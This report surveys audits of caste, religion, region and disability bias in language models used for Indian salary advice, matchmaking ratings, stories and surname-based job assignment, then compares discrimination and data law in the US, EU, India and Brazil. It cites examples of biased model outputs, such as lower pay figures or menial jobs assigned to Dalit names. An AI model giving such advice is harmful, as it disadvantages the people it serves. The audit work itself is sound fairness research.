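*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent test, asked nine language models for advice on pay and prices in India's technology sector. Each request came from an imaginary user who wanted to know what starting salary or annual raise to expect, what counter-offer to make to an employer, or what to charge for freelance work. The test is a counterfactual audit, which changes only a person's group in an otherwise identical input and compares the outputs.

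There are 87 identities: 24 castes, 12 religions, 30 regional groups, 11 categories of disability, five genders and five kinds of place, from large city to village. For the question about starting salaries, the researchers wrote 18 profiles of new graduates from six engineering colleges, with high, average or low marks. They combined each profile with every identity, in three wordings and two languages, which gives 87 × 18 × 3 × 2 = 9,396 prompts. The other questions bring the total to 39,150 prompts. The second language is Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use online.

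To compare two answers, A and B, the researchers divided the difference by the average:

gap = |A − B| ÷ ((A + B) / 2) × 100%

If a model suggests 900,000 rupees a year to a Dalit graduate and 1,100,000 to a Brahmin with the same degree and marks, the gap is 200,000 divided by the average of the two figures, 1,000,000, or 20%. Across all nine models, the average gap between otherwise identical people was 20.2%. The next table gives the average for each model, followed by two results for caste alone.

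| Model | Average gap, all identities | Gap between castes (English) | Consistency of caste ranking (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 8.1% | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.8% | 10.5% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.5% | 11.3% | 0.16 |
| GLM 5.1 | 18.5% | 16.8% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 19.4% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.5% | 29.4% | 0.15 |
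| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.7% | 27.4% | 0.10 |
| Sarvam 105B | 37.9% | 38.3% | 0.09 |

The last column is needed because the gap formula ignores which graduate gets the higher figure. A model that always suggests 950,000 rupees to the Dalit graduate and 1,050,000 to the Brahmin has a gap of 10%. A second model that suggests 800,000 to one and 1,200,000 to the other, with the higher figure going to either at random, has a gap of 40%. Yet over many profiles, the second model gives Dalits and Brahmins the same average. The first model puts Dalits at a disadvantage as a group, while the second gives many individuals bad advice without favouring either caste.

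Nair and colleagues measured consistency with a statistic called Kendall's W. For each combination of profile and wording, they ranked the identities by the amount that the model suggested, then calculated how well the rankings agreed. With m rankings of n identities:

W = 12S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each identity's rank total and the average total. If ten rankings of three castes are identical, the totals are 10, 20 and 30, so S is 200 and W is 2,400 / 2,400 = 1. If the order is random, the totals are nearly equal and W is close to 0. The highest W values for caste in English, about 0.27, show a definite tendency to place the same castes higher, but the order is far from fixed.

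Sarvam 105B, the one model built in India, had the largest gaps and the least consistent ranking of castes. In English, 77.5% of its paired answers differed by more than 10%, compared with 19.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But its caste rankings agreed so little that the result was not statistically significant in either language. The rankings also changed with the wording of the question. Between the two least similar wordings, its English rankings had a correlation of 0.006, compared with 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These results provide no evidence that Sarvam ranks Dalits below Brahmins. Its answers change a great deal when the caste label changes, but they might change as much with an irrelevant detail, such as the user's favourite sport. An auditor could check this by adding pairs of prompts that differ in such a detail.

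A large gap is still a problem for the person asking, even if it is unstable. A graduate normally asks only once and may base their salary negotiation on a low figure. But the way to fix erratic answers may be to make the model handle numbers more reliably, rather than to change how it treats caste.

The Sarvam result shows that deployers cannot assume a local model is safer. It does not show that local training made things worse, because Sarvam also differs from Gemini in size, other aspects of training and much else, and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, also combines large gaps with low consistency. These differences between the models also make it impossible to tell from the comparison how much of the bias in the US models is transfer failure.

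The largest gaps were usually between city and village rather than between castes, and gaps by disability were typically among the next largest. Across multiple tasks, several models suggested more money for people with no disability than for otherwise identical people with an intellectual disability. Some gaps favor the group with the lower figure. For example, when freelancers asked what to charge, the models often recommended a lower price for a customer from a village than for one from a large city.

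The size of the gap also varied with language. DeepSeek's average gap rose from 26.7% in English to 38.7% in Hinglish, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. A provider that tested only in English would have underestimated DeepSeek's gap in Hinglish and overestimated Claude Haiku 4.5's.

The audit covers only single-question conversations with users who work in technology, and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. The figures describe particular versions of the models, and providers change these often.

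### Rating marriage partners

In India, marriage is a more obvious place than pay to look for caste bias, because many families still make caste a condition of marriage. Naik and colleagues took 200 real profiles, half men's and half women's, from Shaadi.com, a large matrimonial website. They wrote a version of each profile for every combination of five castes and five income levels, changing nothing else, for a total of 5,000 profiles. Five language models then rated the profiles from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability. The researchers prompted each model to answer as a 25-year-old of a stated caste who was open to love but came from a traditional family.

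Same-caste matches received average ratings up to about 30% higher than other matches. With GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, a Brahmin man's estimated rating for social acceptance was 9.8 for a Brahmin woman and 6.5 for a Dalit woman, after adjusting for income and other traits. Income made much less difference than caste. For male evaluators, each step of distance in the caste order lowered a woman's rating by about 1.0 point, while moving from the highest income bracket to the lowest lowered it by about 0.3.

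Preferring one's own caste doesn't necessarily mean believing that some castes are better. A Dalit man's estimated rating was 9.6 for a Dalit woman and 5.8 for a Brahmin. To look for a hierarchy, the researchers compared candidates whose castes were equally far above and below the evaluator's. The higher-caste candidate got the better rating in 88 of 120 comparisons. GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro also preferred marriages in which the man, rather than the woman, had the higher caste, in line with a rule in classical Brahmanical texts. A provider who had thought only about race would have had no reason to test for this preference.

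BharatGPT, a small Indian-built model, also rated Dalit candidates below average, but it did not consistently prefer same-caste matches. The main caste-related difference was that it rated everyone lower when it answered from a Dalit's point of view.

The prompt may explain part of these results. A model asked to answer for someone from a traditional family could give a low rating because it correctly predicts that the family would object. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that separating such a prediction from the model's own bias would require prompts with and without the evaluator's identity. The distinction may matter little for a matrimonial website, because if it ranked candidates by these scores, Dalits would appear lower in the results either way.

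### Default Indians and stock roles

Language models also fill in details that users leave out. Seth and colleagues tested which details GPT-4 Turbo adds about Indians by having it write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four states. Half the prompts asked for the main characters' caste where relevant, and the researchers compared how often each group appeared with its share of the state's population.

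The General castes were heavily overrepresented. In birth stories set in Uttar Pradesh, their share was 54 percentage points above their share of the population. Odisha had the smallest excess, at 34 points. The paper takes its population shares from the 2011 census, which did not separate the General castes from Other Backward Classes, so the exact differences are uncertain, but better figures are unlikely to eliminate differences this large. When the prompt did not ask for caste, the stories were overwhelmingly Hindu, although Muslims make up 14% of the population.

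Asking for "another" or "a different" story had inconsistent effects. In Rajasthan, asking for another birth story pushed the General castes below their true share, while in Uttar Pradesh they remained as much as 43 points above it. The researchers suspect that the model turns a modest majority in its training text into a near-total majority in its stories, because it tends to produce the most likely answer. If so, adding more text about Dalits and Muslims would not be enough unless it changed which answer was most likely. The researchers could not examine the training data to test this explanation.

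In every state, far more couples in the model's wedding stories crossed caste categories than real couples do. The rate was close to what random pairing would produce, which is the sum of p × (1 − p) over the categories, where p is each category's share of the population. With shares of 30%, 45% and 25%, for example, 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.19, or about 65%, of couples would cross categories. The model seems to have assigned castes to the couples without accounting for how caste affects marriage. It also invented caste names, most often in the Odisha stories, where 18.2% were not real.

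A real applicant ran into a similar default. *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*, an October 2025 article by Christopher in *MIT Technology Review*, describes how Dhiraj Singha asked ChatGPT to polish the English in his application for a sociology fellowship in Bengaluru. ChatGPT also gave his surname as Sharma, which suggests a privileged caste, whereas Singha signals that he is a Dalit. The application did not mention his surname, so the chatbot had apparently guessed a high-caste name from the "s" in his email address rather than rejected a Dalit one. The magazine also investigated other OpenAI products. According to the forum post *Why AI Caste bias is more Dangerous than you think*, three of the first ten images that the video generator Sora produced for "a Dalit behaviour" showed animals.

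When a prompt does name a group, models often stereotype it. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 85 castes, religions, regional groups and tribes, using 20,000 hand-checked scenario templates. In one task, models chose the more plausible of two versions of an event, such as a theft, that differed only in the culprit's group. In scenarios about crime, they picked the Dalit version in nearly 70% of comparisons and the Brahmin version in fewer than 35%, where an even-handed choice would give 50%. Other tasks measured how often models linked a group to a stereotype about it. The rate was nearly 72% for Dalits and 40% for Brahmins, against 33% for random answers.

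The only information these tasks give the model about each person is the name of their group. A recruiter's chatbot would also have qualifications and experience to consider, so the figures can't be used to estimate a rejection rate. They do show what a model may rely on when the evidence about two people is evenly balanced.

They also leave open whether models treat caste any worse than the groups that US providers routinely test. A University of Washington study examined this with 1,920 chatbot conversations about recruiting nurses, doctors, teachers and software developers. *Caste bias* (2025), a blog post that quotes an account of the study, reports that open-source models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo produced significantly more harmful content about caste than about race as Western countries understand it. This result would be expected if providers had worked on race and overlooked caste,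 but the comparison can't rule out other causes, such as differences in the training text. The models are also now old.

### Do people state their caste to a chatbot?

*RupeeBias*, *FairI Tales* and the matchmaking audit all put the group's name in the prompt. A software engineer asking for advice about a raise would not normally mention their caste, and most CVs don't mention it. One could argue that these tests measure how models react to an unusual request, and that ordinary users have little to worry about.

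People routinely state their caste in some settings. The matchmaking site Shaadi.com has a field for it, and applicants for reserved public jobs have to declare their category. For other settings, the best evidence of bias comes from tests that use surnames. In *DECASTE* (2025), Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues gave nine models two Indian names and a shuffled list of words, and told them to assign each word to one of the two people. In one example, the model assigned scientist, dentist and financial analyst to Usha Bansal, and unskilled plumbing, construction work and manual scavenging to Pinki Ahirwar.

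The researchers scored the answers as follows:

bias = 2 × (words assigned according to the stereotype ÷ all words) − 1

A score of 0 means that half the words followed the stereotype, and 1 means that all of them did. When one name came from a dominant caste and the other from a Dalit or Shudra community, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.72, which means about 86% of the words followed the stereotype. When both names came from dominant castes, it scored 0.36. Nobody had mentioned caste, so the difference must have come from the names.

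In a second task, the model invented short descriptions of two people from named castes and decided which of them should do which job. GPT-4o scored 0.74, almost the same as with surnames. Because the tasks were different, the similar scores do not prove that a surname has as much effect as a stated caste, but they are evidence against the idea that the bias appears only when someone names a caste.

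Explicit caste labels can make a model look less biased than it is. Two versions of Meta's Llama 2 declined to do the second task when it used labels, apparently because the mention of caste triggered their safety training. When given surnames instead, they did the task and scored 0.62 and 0.30. An auditor who used only labels would have recorded both models as cautious and missed the stereotypes that a recruiter would have received after pasting in a list of names.

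Vijayaraghavan and colleagues chose surnames clearly linked to one caste. They excluded surnames that official lists link to different castes in different regions, as well as common neutral ones such as Kumar. A model could therefore infer much less about an applicant's caste from the name Kumar than from Pinki Ahirwar. The task also required the model to assign every word to one of two people, with no option to answer that a name is no guide to a job.

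*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias*, a small July 2026 audit by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, suggests that newer models still respond to surnames. It used a handful of prompts to Grok, Gemini and Claude. All three gave dominant-caste surnames, such as Sharma, to the most intelligent engineer in an office and the head of a research lab. For a person doing manual scavenging, Grok chose Valmiki, a surname of communities long forced into that work, while Claude chose Kumar and Gemini chose Verma. When asked about a successful entrepreneur named Sunita Kamble, whose surname is Dalit, Gemini described the founder of a sustainable packaging company who created opportunities for marginalised women. When the surname was Sharma, it described the founder of a venture-backed health technology company.

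The center is an advocacy group, and its examples show what can happen but not how often. In the same audit, Claude wrote "As a Dalit physician" into one professional biography and deleted the word "Dalit" from another. None of the examples involves choosing between applicants. Nair and colleagues cite separate research that found caste-linked bias when language models screened CVs, which is much closer to what a recruiter in Mumbai would ask a chatbot to do.

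## What counts as unlawful discrimination in the US, the EU, India and Brazil

An employer that relies on a hiring model that gives Dalit applicants lower scores may be breaking the law in one country and not in another, even though the harm to those applicants is the same. Suppose an employer using the US hiring score selects 120 of 200 applicants from one group (60%) and 90 of 200 from another (45%), so the ratio of selection rates is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Nobody at the company or the provider meant to favour either group. Whether this is unlawful depends on which groups they are, whether the employer is private, whether a claimant has to prove intent, what counts as a good reason for the gap, and who has to prove that reason.

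### The United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal statutes cover disability and, for people aged 40 or over, age. Claimants can allege disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination such as rejecting an applicant for being Black, or disparate impact. Under disparate impact, a neutral practice is unlawful, even without intent, if it falls more harshly on a protected group and the employer has no sufficient business reason for it.

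The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). The company required workers to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often than White ones, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

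*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) sets out the three steps of a case involving an AI model. The claimant first shows that a practice, such as the hiring score, puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The employer can then defend the score as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer as well. A rejected applicant can rarely train a rival hiring model to prove this, and the provider can withhold its data as a trade secret. Cen and colleagues propose training as few as seven small models and extrapolating from them how far a large one could narrow the gap between groups without losing accuracy. So far they have tested this only on synthetic data.

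The four-fifths rule belongs to the first step, but 0.8 is not a strict cut-off. Under the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. A standard check for chance divides the gap by its standard error. The overall selection rate here is 210 / 400 = 0.525, so:

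z = (0.60 − 0.45) ÷ √(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 3.0

A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in 300. US courts often treat a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as significant. If the employer had selected 12 of 20 applicants from one group and 9 of 20 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap would be only 0.95 standard deviations, and chance would produce one that large about a third of the time.

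The four-fifths rule often flags chance differences when groups are small. If a procedure selects half of all applicants at random, and each group has 20 applicants, it fails the rule about 46% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found large errors in both directions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the same pattern for fixed thresholds in AI audits, with false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) also lists selectivity as a limitation. For example, an employer that selects 90% of one group and 75% of another passes with a ratio of 0.83, although it rejects the second group two and a half times as often as the first.

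### Federal enforcement since April 2025

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how employers could assess AI selection tools for disparate impact. President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025) directs every federal agency to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Bloomberg Law reported in September 2025 that the EEOC would close workers' disparate-impact charges, according to a letter by the Democratic congressman Bobby Scott. The EEOC's enforcement plan now favours disparate treatment, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*. In lending, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule ended the use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with effect from 21 July 2026.

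The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the opinion in which the Justice Department rejected the EEOC's guidelines, would also make claims much harder to win. It treats aptitude tests and similar procedures as job-related unless the claimant can show they are irrational or arbitrary, and any alternative would have to match the employer's practice in cost as well as effectiveness. Its main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will choose people by race to avoid it. On this reading, a statistical gap matters only as a sign of probable intentional discrimination.

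None of this repeals Title VII. The Justice Department's opinion is not a court ruling, and workers can still bring their own suits. The EEOC planned to repeal parts of its guidelines effective January 2027, but the National Law Review noted that the agency had not yet issued a final rule. State laws remain in force, and disparate impact still applies in housing and mortgage cases, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). An employer that stops testing its hiring score because the EEOC has lost interest could therefore lose in court. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers.

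### The European Union

EU law on discrimination consists mostly of directives, which each member state must turn into national law. A directive of 2000 covers racial and ethnic origin in employment, education, social protection, and goods and services. A second directive from the same year covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment. Other directives cover sex discrimination. The resulting national laws bind private firms as well as public bodies.

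Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. As in Britain, an apparently neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is proportionate. In EU law, a practice is proportionate if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. An employer that wants to interview capable people has a legitimate aim. The hiring score is appropriate if it helps to find them, and necessary if no equally suitable method would do less harm. So a European employer has to address possible alternatives as part of its defence, while a US claimant has to prove that an alternative exists.

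Under EU law, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. In Meister (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that the employer's refusal to give any information could help establish that presumption.

Judges can use statistics, but they don't decide cases by a fixed ratio. In Seymour-Smith (1999), 77.4% of British men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal, a ratio of 0.89, well above four fifths. The Court of Justice doubted that this gap was large enough to suggest discrimination, but said a smaller gap could be if it persisted for years. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found that the persistent gap put women at a disadvantage, though the government had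 justified the rule.

A court also has to consider circumstances that a ratio leaves out. In CHEZ (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said that residents of the district tampered with the meters. The Court of Justice held that the disadvantage didn't have to be especially serious, and left it to the Bulgarian court to decide whether the company could have protected its meters in a less offensive way. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can therefore pass a fairness metric and still discriminate unlawfully, or fail one and be lawful.

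### India

India's Constitution prohibits caste discrimination, but the prohibition applies mainly to the state. Article 14 guarantees equality before the law. Article 15 forbids the state to discriminate against citizens solely on grounds of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth. Article 16 guarantees equal opportunity in public employment and adds descent and residence to the prohibited grounds.

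India's Supreme Court has held that the constitution's equality guarantees can cover unintended effects. In Lt. Col. Nitisha v. Union of India (2021), the Army was considering women officers for permanent posts after years of excluding them. It required the women to meet a medical standard that male officers had met at a much younger age. The court called this indirect discrimination and adopted a test from Canadian law, under which courts consider whether a rule affects one group disproportionately and whether it reinforces that group's disadvantage. The court set no numerical threshold.

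For this purpose "the state" includes government departments, state-owned companies and public-sector banks, but not ordinary private firms. In Federal Bank v. Sagar Thomas (2003), the Supreme Court held that regulation by the central bank did not make a private bank answerable in the same way. An applicant rejected by the State Bank of India can therefore rely on Articles 14 to 16, but one rejected by a private bank generally can't. Borrowers can also argue from the part of Article 15 that forbids discrimination in access to shops, even private ones. In 2011 the Supreme Court read "shops" broadly enough to include a private medical college, but it is far from settled whether the word also covers a lender's credit model.

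India's Parliament has filled some of the gap with separate statutes. The Code on Wages, for example, forbids private employers to discriminate by sex in recruitment and pay, but no general statute does the same for caste or religion.

Indian criminal law applies to private people who discriminate by caste. Article 17 of the Constitution abolishes untouchability, and a 1955 statute punishes anyone who keeps a person out of a job on the ground of untouchability. Since an amendment that took effect in 2016, the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act of 1989 has also made it a crime to obstruct a member of these groups from taking a job open to others, or to impose an economic boycott on them, which can mean refusing to do business with them. The penalty under the 1989 Act for these offences is six months to five years in prison.

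These offences apply much more readily to a manager who tells a recruiter to reject applicants with Dalit surnames than to an employer who trusts a biased score. A prosecutor has to prove a criminal act beyond reasonable doubt and connect it to the victim's caste. The 1989 Act also protects only Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, so it leaves out Other Backward Classes, as well as Christian and Muslim Dalits, who don't legally belong to the Scheduled Castes.

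### Brazil

Brazil's Constitution binds private employers more directly. Article 7 forbids differences in pay, duties and hiring criteria based on sex, age, colour or marital status. In 1996 the Supreme Court applied the general guarantee of equality to Air France, which had denied a Brazilian employee benefits that it gave to French staff. A 1995 statute also bans discrimination in hiring based on sex, origin, race, colour, disability and age, "among others", so the list is not exhaustive.

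Brazil's 1989 racism statute makes it a crime, punishable by two to five years in prison, to deny someone a job in a private company because of race, colour, ethnicity, religion or national origin. Under Brazil's general criminal law, an offence requires intent unless a statute provides otherwise. The Statute of Racial Equality (2010) defines racial discrimination as a distinction based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin whose object is to restrict equal rights, and the word "object" also suggests a purpose.

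Brazil's rule on indirect discrimination comes from a treaty, the Inter-American Convention against Racism. Congress approved it by the procedure that gives human rights treaties constitutional rank, and the government brought it into force domestically in 2022. Much like EU law, the convention treats a seemingly neutral practice that disadvantages a racial group as discriminatory unless the practice has a reasonable and legitimate justification. Labour judges can also shift the burden of proof to an employer that is better placed to produce the evidence.

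Brazilian courts have been reluctant to rely on statistics alone. In the 2000s, labour courts in Brasília rejected suits in which prosecutors used workforce statistics to accuse large private banks of racial discrimination. The convention had not yet taken effect, so a similar case might end differently now, but a claimant would still be wise to present other evidence as well.

The table compares the rules that apply to hiring.

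| | US (federal law) | EU | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main characteristics | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age, disability | Racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Religion, race, caste, sex, descent, birthplace, residence (public jobs) | Race, colour, sex, age, origin, disability and others |
| Private employers | Yes, with 15 or more staff for Title VII | Yes | Only under particular statutes | Yes |
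| Is intent necessary? | Not for disparate impact | Not for indirect discrimination | Not against the state; generally yes for caste crimes | Not under the 2022 convention; yes for racism crimes |
| Justification for a neutral practice | Job-related and consistent with business necessity | Legitimate aim, appropriate and necessary means | The state must justify the rule; private firms often need no justification | Reasonable and legitimate aim |
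| Who proves it? | Employer proves necessity; claimant proves a better alternative | Employer, once the claimant raises a presumption | Claimant shows the effect, then the state justifies it; prosecutor proves crimes | Normally the claimant, but a judge can shift the burden |

### The same 400 applicants in each country

If the two groups are White and Black applicants in the United States, a ratio of 0.75 with a z of 3.0 would normally be enough for a claimant to pass the first step. The employer would then need evidence that the score predicts good work. If it had that evidence, the claimant would have to find an equally effective alternative. The EEOC is unlikely to bring such a case at present, so the applicants would probably have to pay for their own lawyers.

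US claimants alleging caste discrimination have an extra problem because no federal statute names caste. They could argue that caste is a form of race, national origin or religion. This argument gained support in 1987, when the Supreme Court held that an older civil rights statute against race discrimination covered ancestry. Seattle explicitly banned caste discrimination in 2023, but California's governor vetoed a similar state bill that year, saying that existing law already prohibited caste discrimination.

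An EU court could presume racial discrimination from the same 15-point gap, although it would look at the whole recruitment process first. The employer would then have to show that the score serves a legitimate aim and that no less harmful method would achieve it. A caste claim depends on whether caste is part of "ethnic origin", which the directive doesn't define. In 2014, when Britain still applied the directive, a British appeal tribunal held that caste could be, but that ruling doesn't bind courts in the EU.

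In India the answer depends on whether the employer is public or private. Suppose the groups are people from the north-east, whom other Indians often treat as racially different, and everyone else. A public employer would have to defend the gap under Articles 14 and 16, while a private employer could usually ignore it. If the groups are Dalits and dominant castes, the claim against a public employer is easier to frame, because Article 16 names caste. A private employer would face a criminal case only if someone could prove much more than the ratio, such as that managers knew the score was excluding Dalits and used it for that purpose.

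In Brazil, the Constitution, the 1995 statute and the convention would allow *negra* and *branca* applicants to bring the strongest version of the case against either kind of employer. Labour prosecutors could also sue for the whole group. The Statute of Racial Equality defines the Black population as people who call themselves *preta* or *parda*, which gives an auditor a legal reason to combine them. But the Constitution also forbids discrimination by colour, so a *preta* applicant could still object to a gap that doesn't show in the combined figure.

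Brazilian law doesn't mention caste, but both the Statute and the convention cover discrimination by ancestry. Brazil is also party to the global treaty against racial discrimination, and the UN committee that monitors that treaty has interpreted "descent" to include caste since 2002. In a 2003 case about antisemitic books, Brazil's Supreme Court treated race as a social category rather than a biological one. A Dalit immigrant who faced caste discrimination in São Paulo would therefore have a plausible legal claim.

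### Collecting race or caste to check for bias

An employer can't calculate the ratio of 0.75 without knowing each applicant's group, and US rules have long encouraged employers to collect this information. The guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations tell employers to keep selection records by race and sex, and agencies may infer adverse impact if those records are missing. Companies with at least 100 employees have also sent the EEOC yearly workforce figures since 1966. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending those reports (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Its chair argued that the reports could encourage employers to discriminate to diversify their staff. By contrast, US lending rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race, except for mortgages and a few other purposes, so auditors often estimate it from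 surnames and addresses.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits employers from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Consent is one exception, but it must be freely given, and He and colleagues note that job applicants may feel unable to refuse. To address this, they worked with a European recruitment platform that has more than 10 million candidates to build a system in which an independent third party asks for consent only after candidates have their results. Software then encrypts the answers and divides the calculation between the parties, so that the employer sees figures for whole groups but never an individual's ethnicity. The system still depends on enough candidates volunteering their data.

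Amendments to the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, have widened the exceptions. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The article also applies to some other providers and deployers. It refers to duties about the quality of training and test data, so it is less clear whether it covers continuous monitoring of a model already in use.

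Brazil's LGPD also classes racial origin and religion as sensitive, and an employer's general business interests are not enough to justify processing them. The LGPD allows processing without consent when the law requires that processing, and a 2023 statute requires employers to record workers' self-identified race on hiring and dismissal forms. So a São Paulo employer should have racial data on the people it hired but may have none on those it rejected, and it needs both to compare selection rates.

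India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no separate category for sensitive data, so it treats caste like any other personal detail. Under rules issued in 2025, most of the Act's duties take effect in May 2027. A Mumbai employer could ask applicants for their caste with their consent, but applicants might reasonably suspect that the employer would use the answer against them. It is legally easier to arrange a fairness check in India than in the EU, but no general law requires a private employer to act on the result.

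### What a US audit is worth elsewhere

Suppose the provider's US audit reports a selection-rate ratio of 0.85 between Black and White applicants. The audit has no figures for Dalit or *parda* applicants, and the ratios it does report may change with the base rate. In the EU, where the four-fifths rule has no legal standing, the employer would also need evidence that the score identifies good workers and that no method that disadvantages the group less would work as well. An audit under New York City's rule only has to compare selection rates, so it doesn't provide this evidence.

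The provider could reply that an audit is evidence, even if it isn't a legal clearance. A poor US result shows any buyer that the model has a problem, and a claimant abroad might use it to support a presumption of discrimination. A good result for women is at least mildly reassuring in all four systems, since all of them restrict sex discrimination in private hiring. If the provider also has a validation study linking scores to job performance, a European employer can cite the study to argue that the score is appropriate.

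The US guidelines sensibly limit this reply. When an employer has too few applicants for reliable figures, agencies may consider results from the same procedure "in similar circumstances elsewhere". A bank in Mumbai with 30 applicants for a software job could give some weight to the provider's US figures for women if the work and the applicants were very similar, but it could not do the same for caste.

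## Reservation in India and quotas in Brazil

Discrimination law mostly bars employers from considering a person's group when making a decision. India and Brazil also require public bodies to consider it, by reserving some of their jobs and student places for particular groups. A provider that follows US norms builds its hiring score to ignore group membership, leaving out race and removing features that might stand in for it. A state-owned bank in Mumbai that hired strictly in order of this score could break the law, even if the score were perfectly accurate.

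Sambasivan and colleagues trace popular fairness measures such as equalized odds to US law and ideas. Nearly all their interviewees brought up reservation as a way to make models fair in India.

### Who has reserved places in India

The central government uses these shares for jobs that it fills by open competition across the country, and central universities use the same ones.

| Group | Share of places |
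|---|---|
| Scheduled Castes (SC) | 15% |
| Scheduled Tribes (ST) | 7.5% |
| Other Backward Classes (OBC) | 27% |
| Economically Weaker Sections (EWS) | 10% |
| Open to everyone | 40.5% |

The last reserved group is people below an income and property limit who belong to none of the first three groups. States set their own reserved shares, which range from 30% to 80% depending on the policy, according to Sambasivan and colleagues.

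Reservation covers government departments, state-owned companies, public-sector banks, publicly funded colleges and legislatures. In the lower house of Parliament, 84 of the 543 elected seats are reserved for Scheduled Castes, 47 for Scheduled Tribes and none for OBCs. Only members of the relevant group can stand for a reserved seat, but everyone in the constituency votes. Reservation generally doesn't apply to private employers, so an ordinary Mumbai firm that buys the hiring score has no quota to fill.

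In Indra Sawhney (1992), India's Supreme Court held that no more than 50% of places should be reserved except in extraordinary situations. The shares for the first three groups add up to 49.5%. A 2019 constitutional amendment added the 10% for Economically Weaker Sections, which raised the reserved share to 59.5%. The court upheld the amendment by three votes to two in 2022. The majority held that the ceiling applied only to reservation for backward classes.

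A reservation for Scheduled Castes as a whole can go mostly to the better-placed castes among them. In 1975 Punjab therefore gave half of its 25% reservation to Balmikis and Mazhabi Sikhs. The Supreme Court blocked a similar law in Andhra Pradesh in 2004, ruling that Scheduled Castes were a single class that no state could divide. On 1 August 2024, in State of Punjab v. Davinder Singh, seven judges overturned that ruling by six to one.

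The majority found ample evidence that some Scheduled Castes are worse off than others, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Sub-Classification Within Reserved Categories*. A state that divides the group must prove with data that the castes it favours are more disadvantaged and inadequately represented. It can't give those castes all the reserved places or create a separate quota for every caste. Justice Bela Trivedi dissented because the Constitution allows only Parliament to change the list of Scheduled Castes, and she thought that favouring some castes on the list tampered with it. Under the ruling, the legal groups a software provider has to account for can differ between states and change while its product is in use. Telangana, for example, split its 15% Scheduled Caste quota into three parts in 2025.

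### How the selection works

All of these quotas are vertical reservations, in the terms of *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?* (Sönmez and Yenmez, 2021). They work "over and above" open competition, so a Dalit who wins an open post on marks doesn't use up a reserved one. Horizontal reservations cut across the vertical groups and guarantee a minimum number of posts to people with some other disadvantage. The main national example reserves 4% of central government posts for people with disabilities, and several states have a horizontal reservation for women. Everyone from the protected group who gets a post counts towards the minimum, including those who would have won one anyway.

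Without horizontal reservations, the procedure has two steps. The employer first gives the open posts to the candidates with the highest marks, whatever their group. It then gives each group's reserved posts to the highest-ranked members of that group who don't yet have a post. Sönmez and Yenmez note that only this procedure satisfies three principles from Indra Sawhney: higher marks come first within a group, reserved posts are over and above open ones, and no post stays empty while someone eligible wants it.

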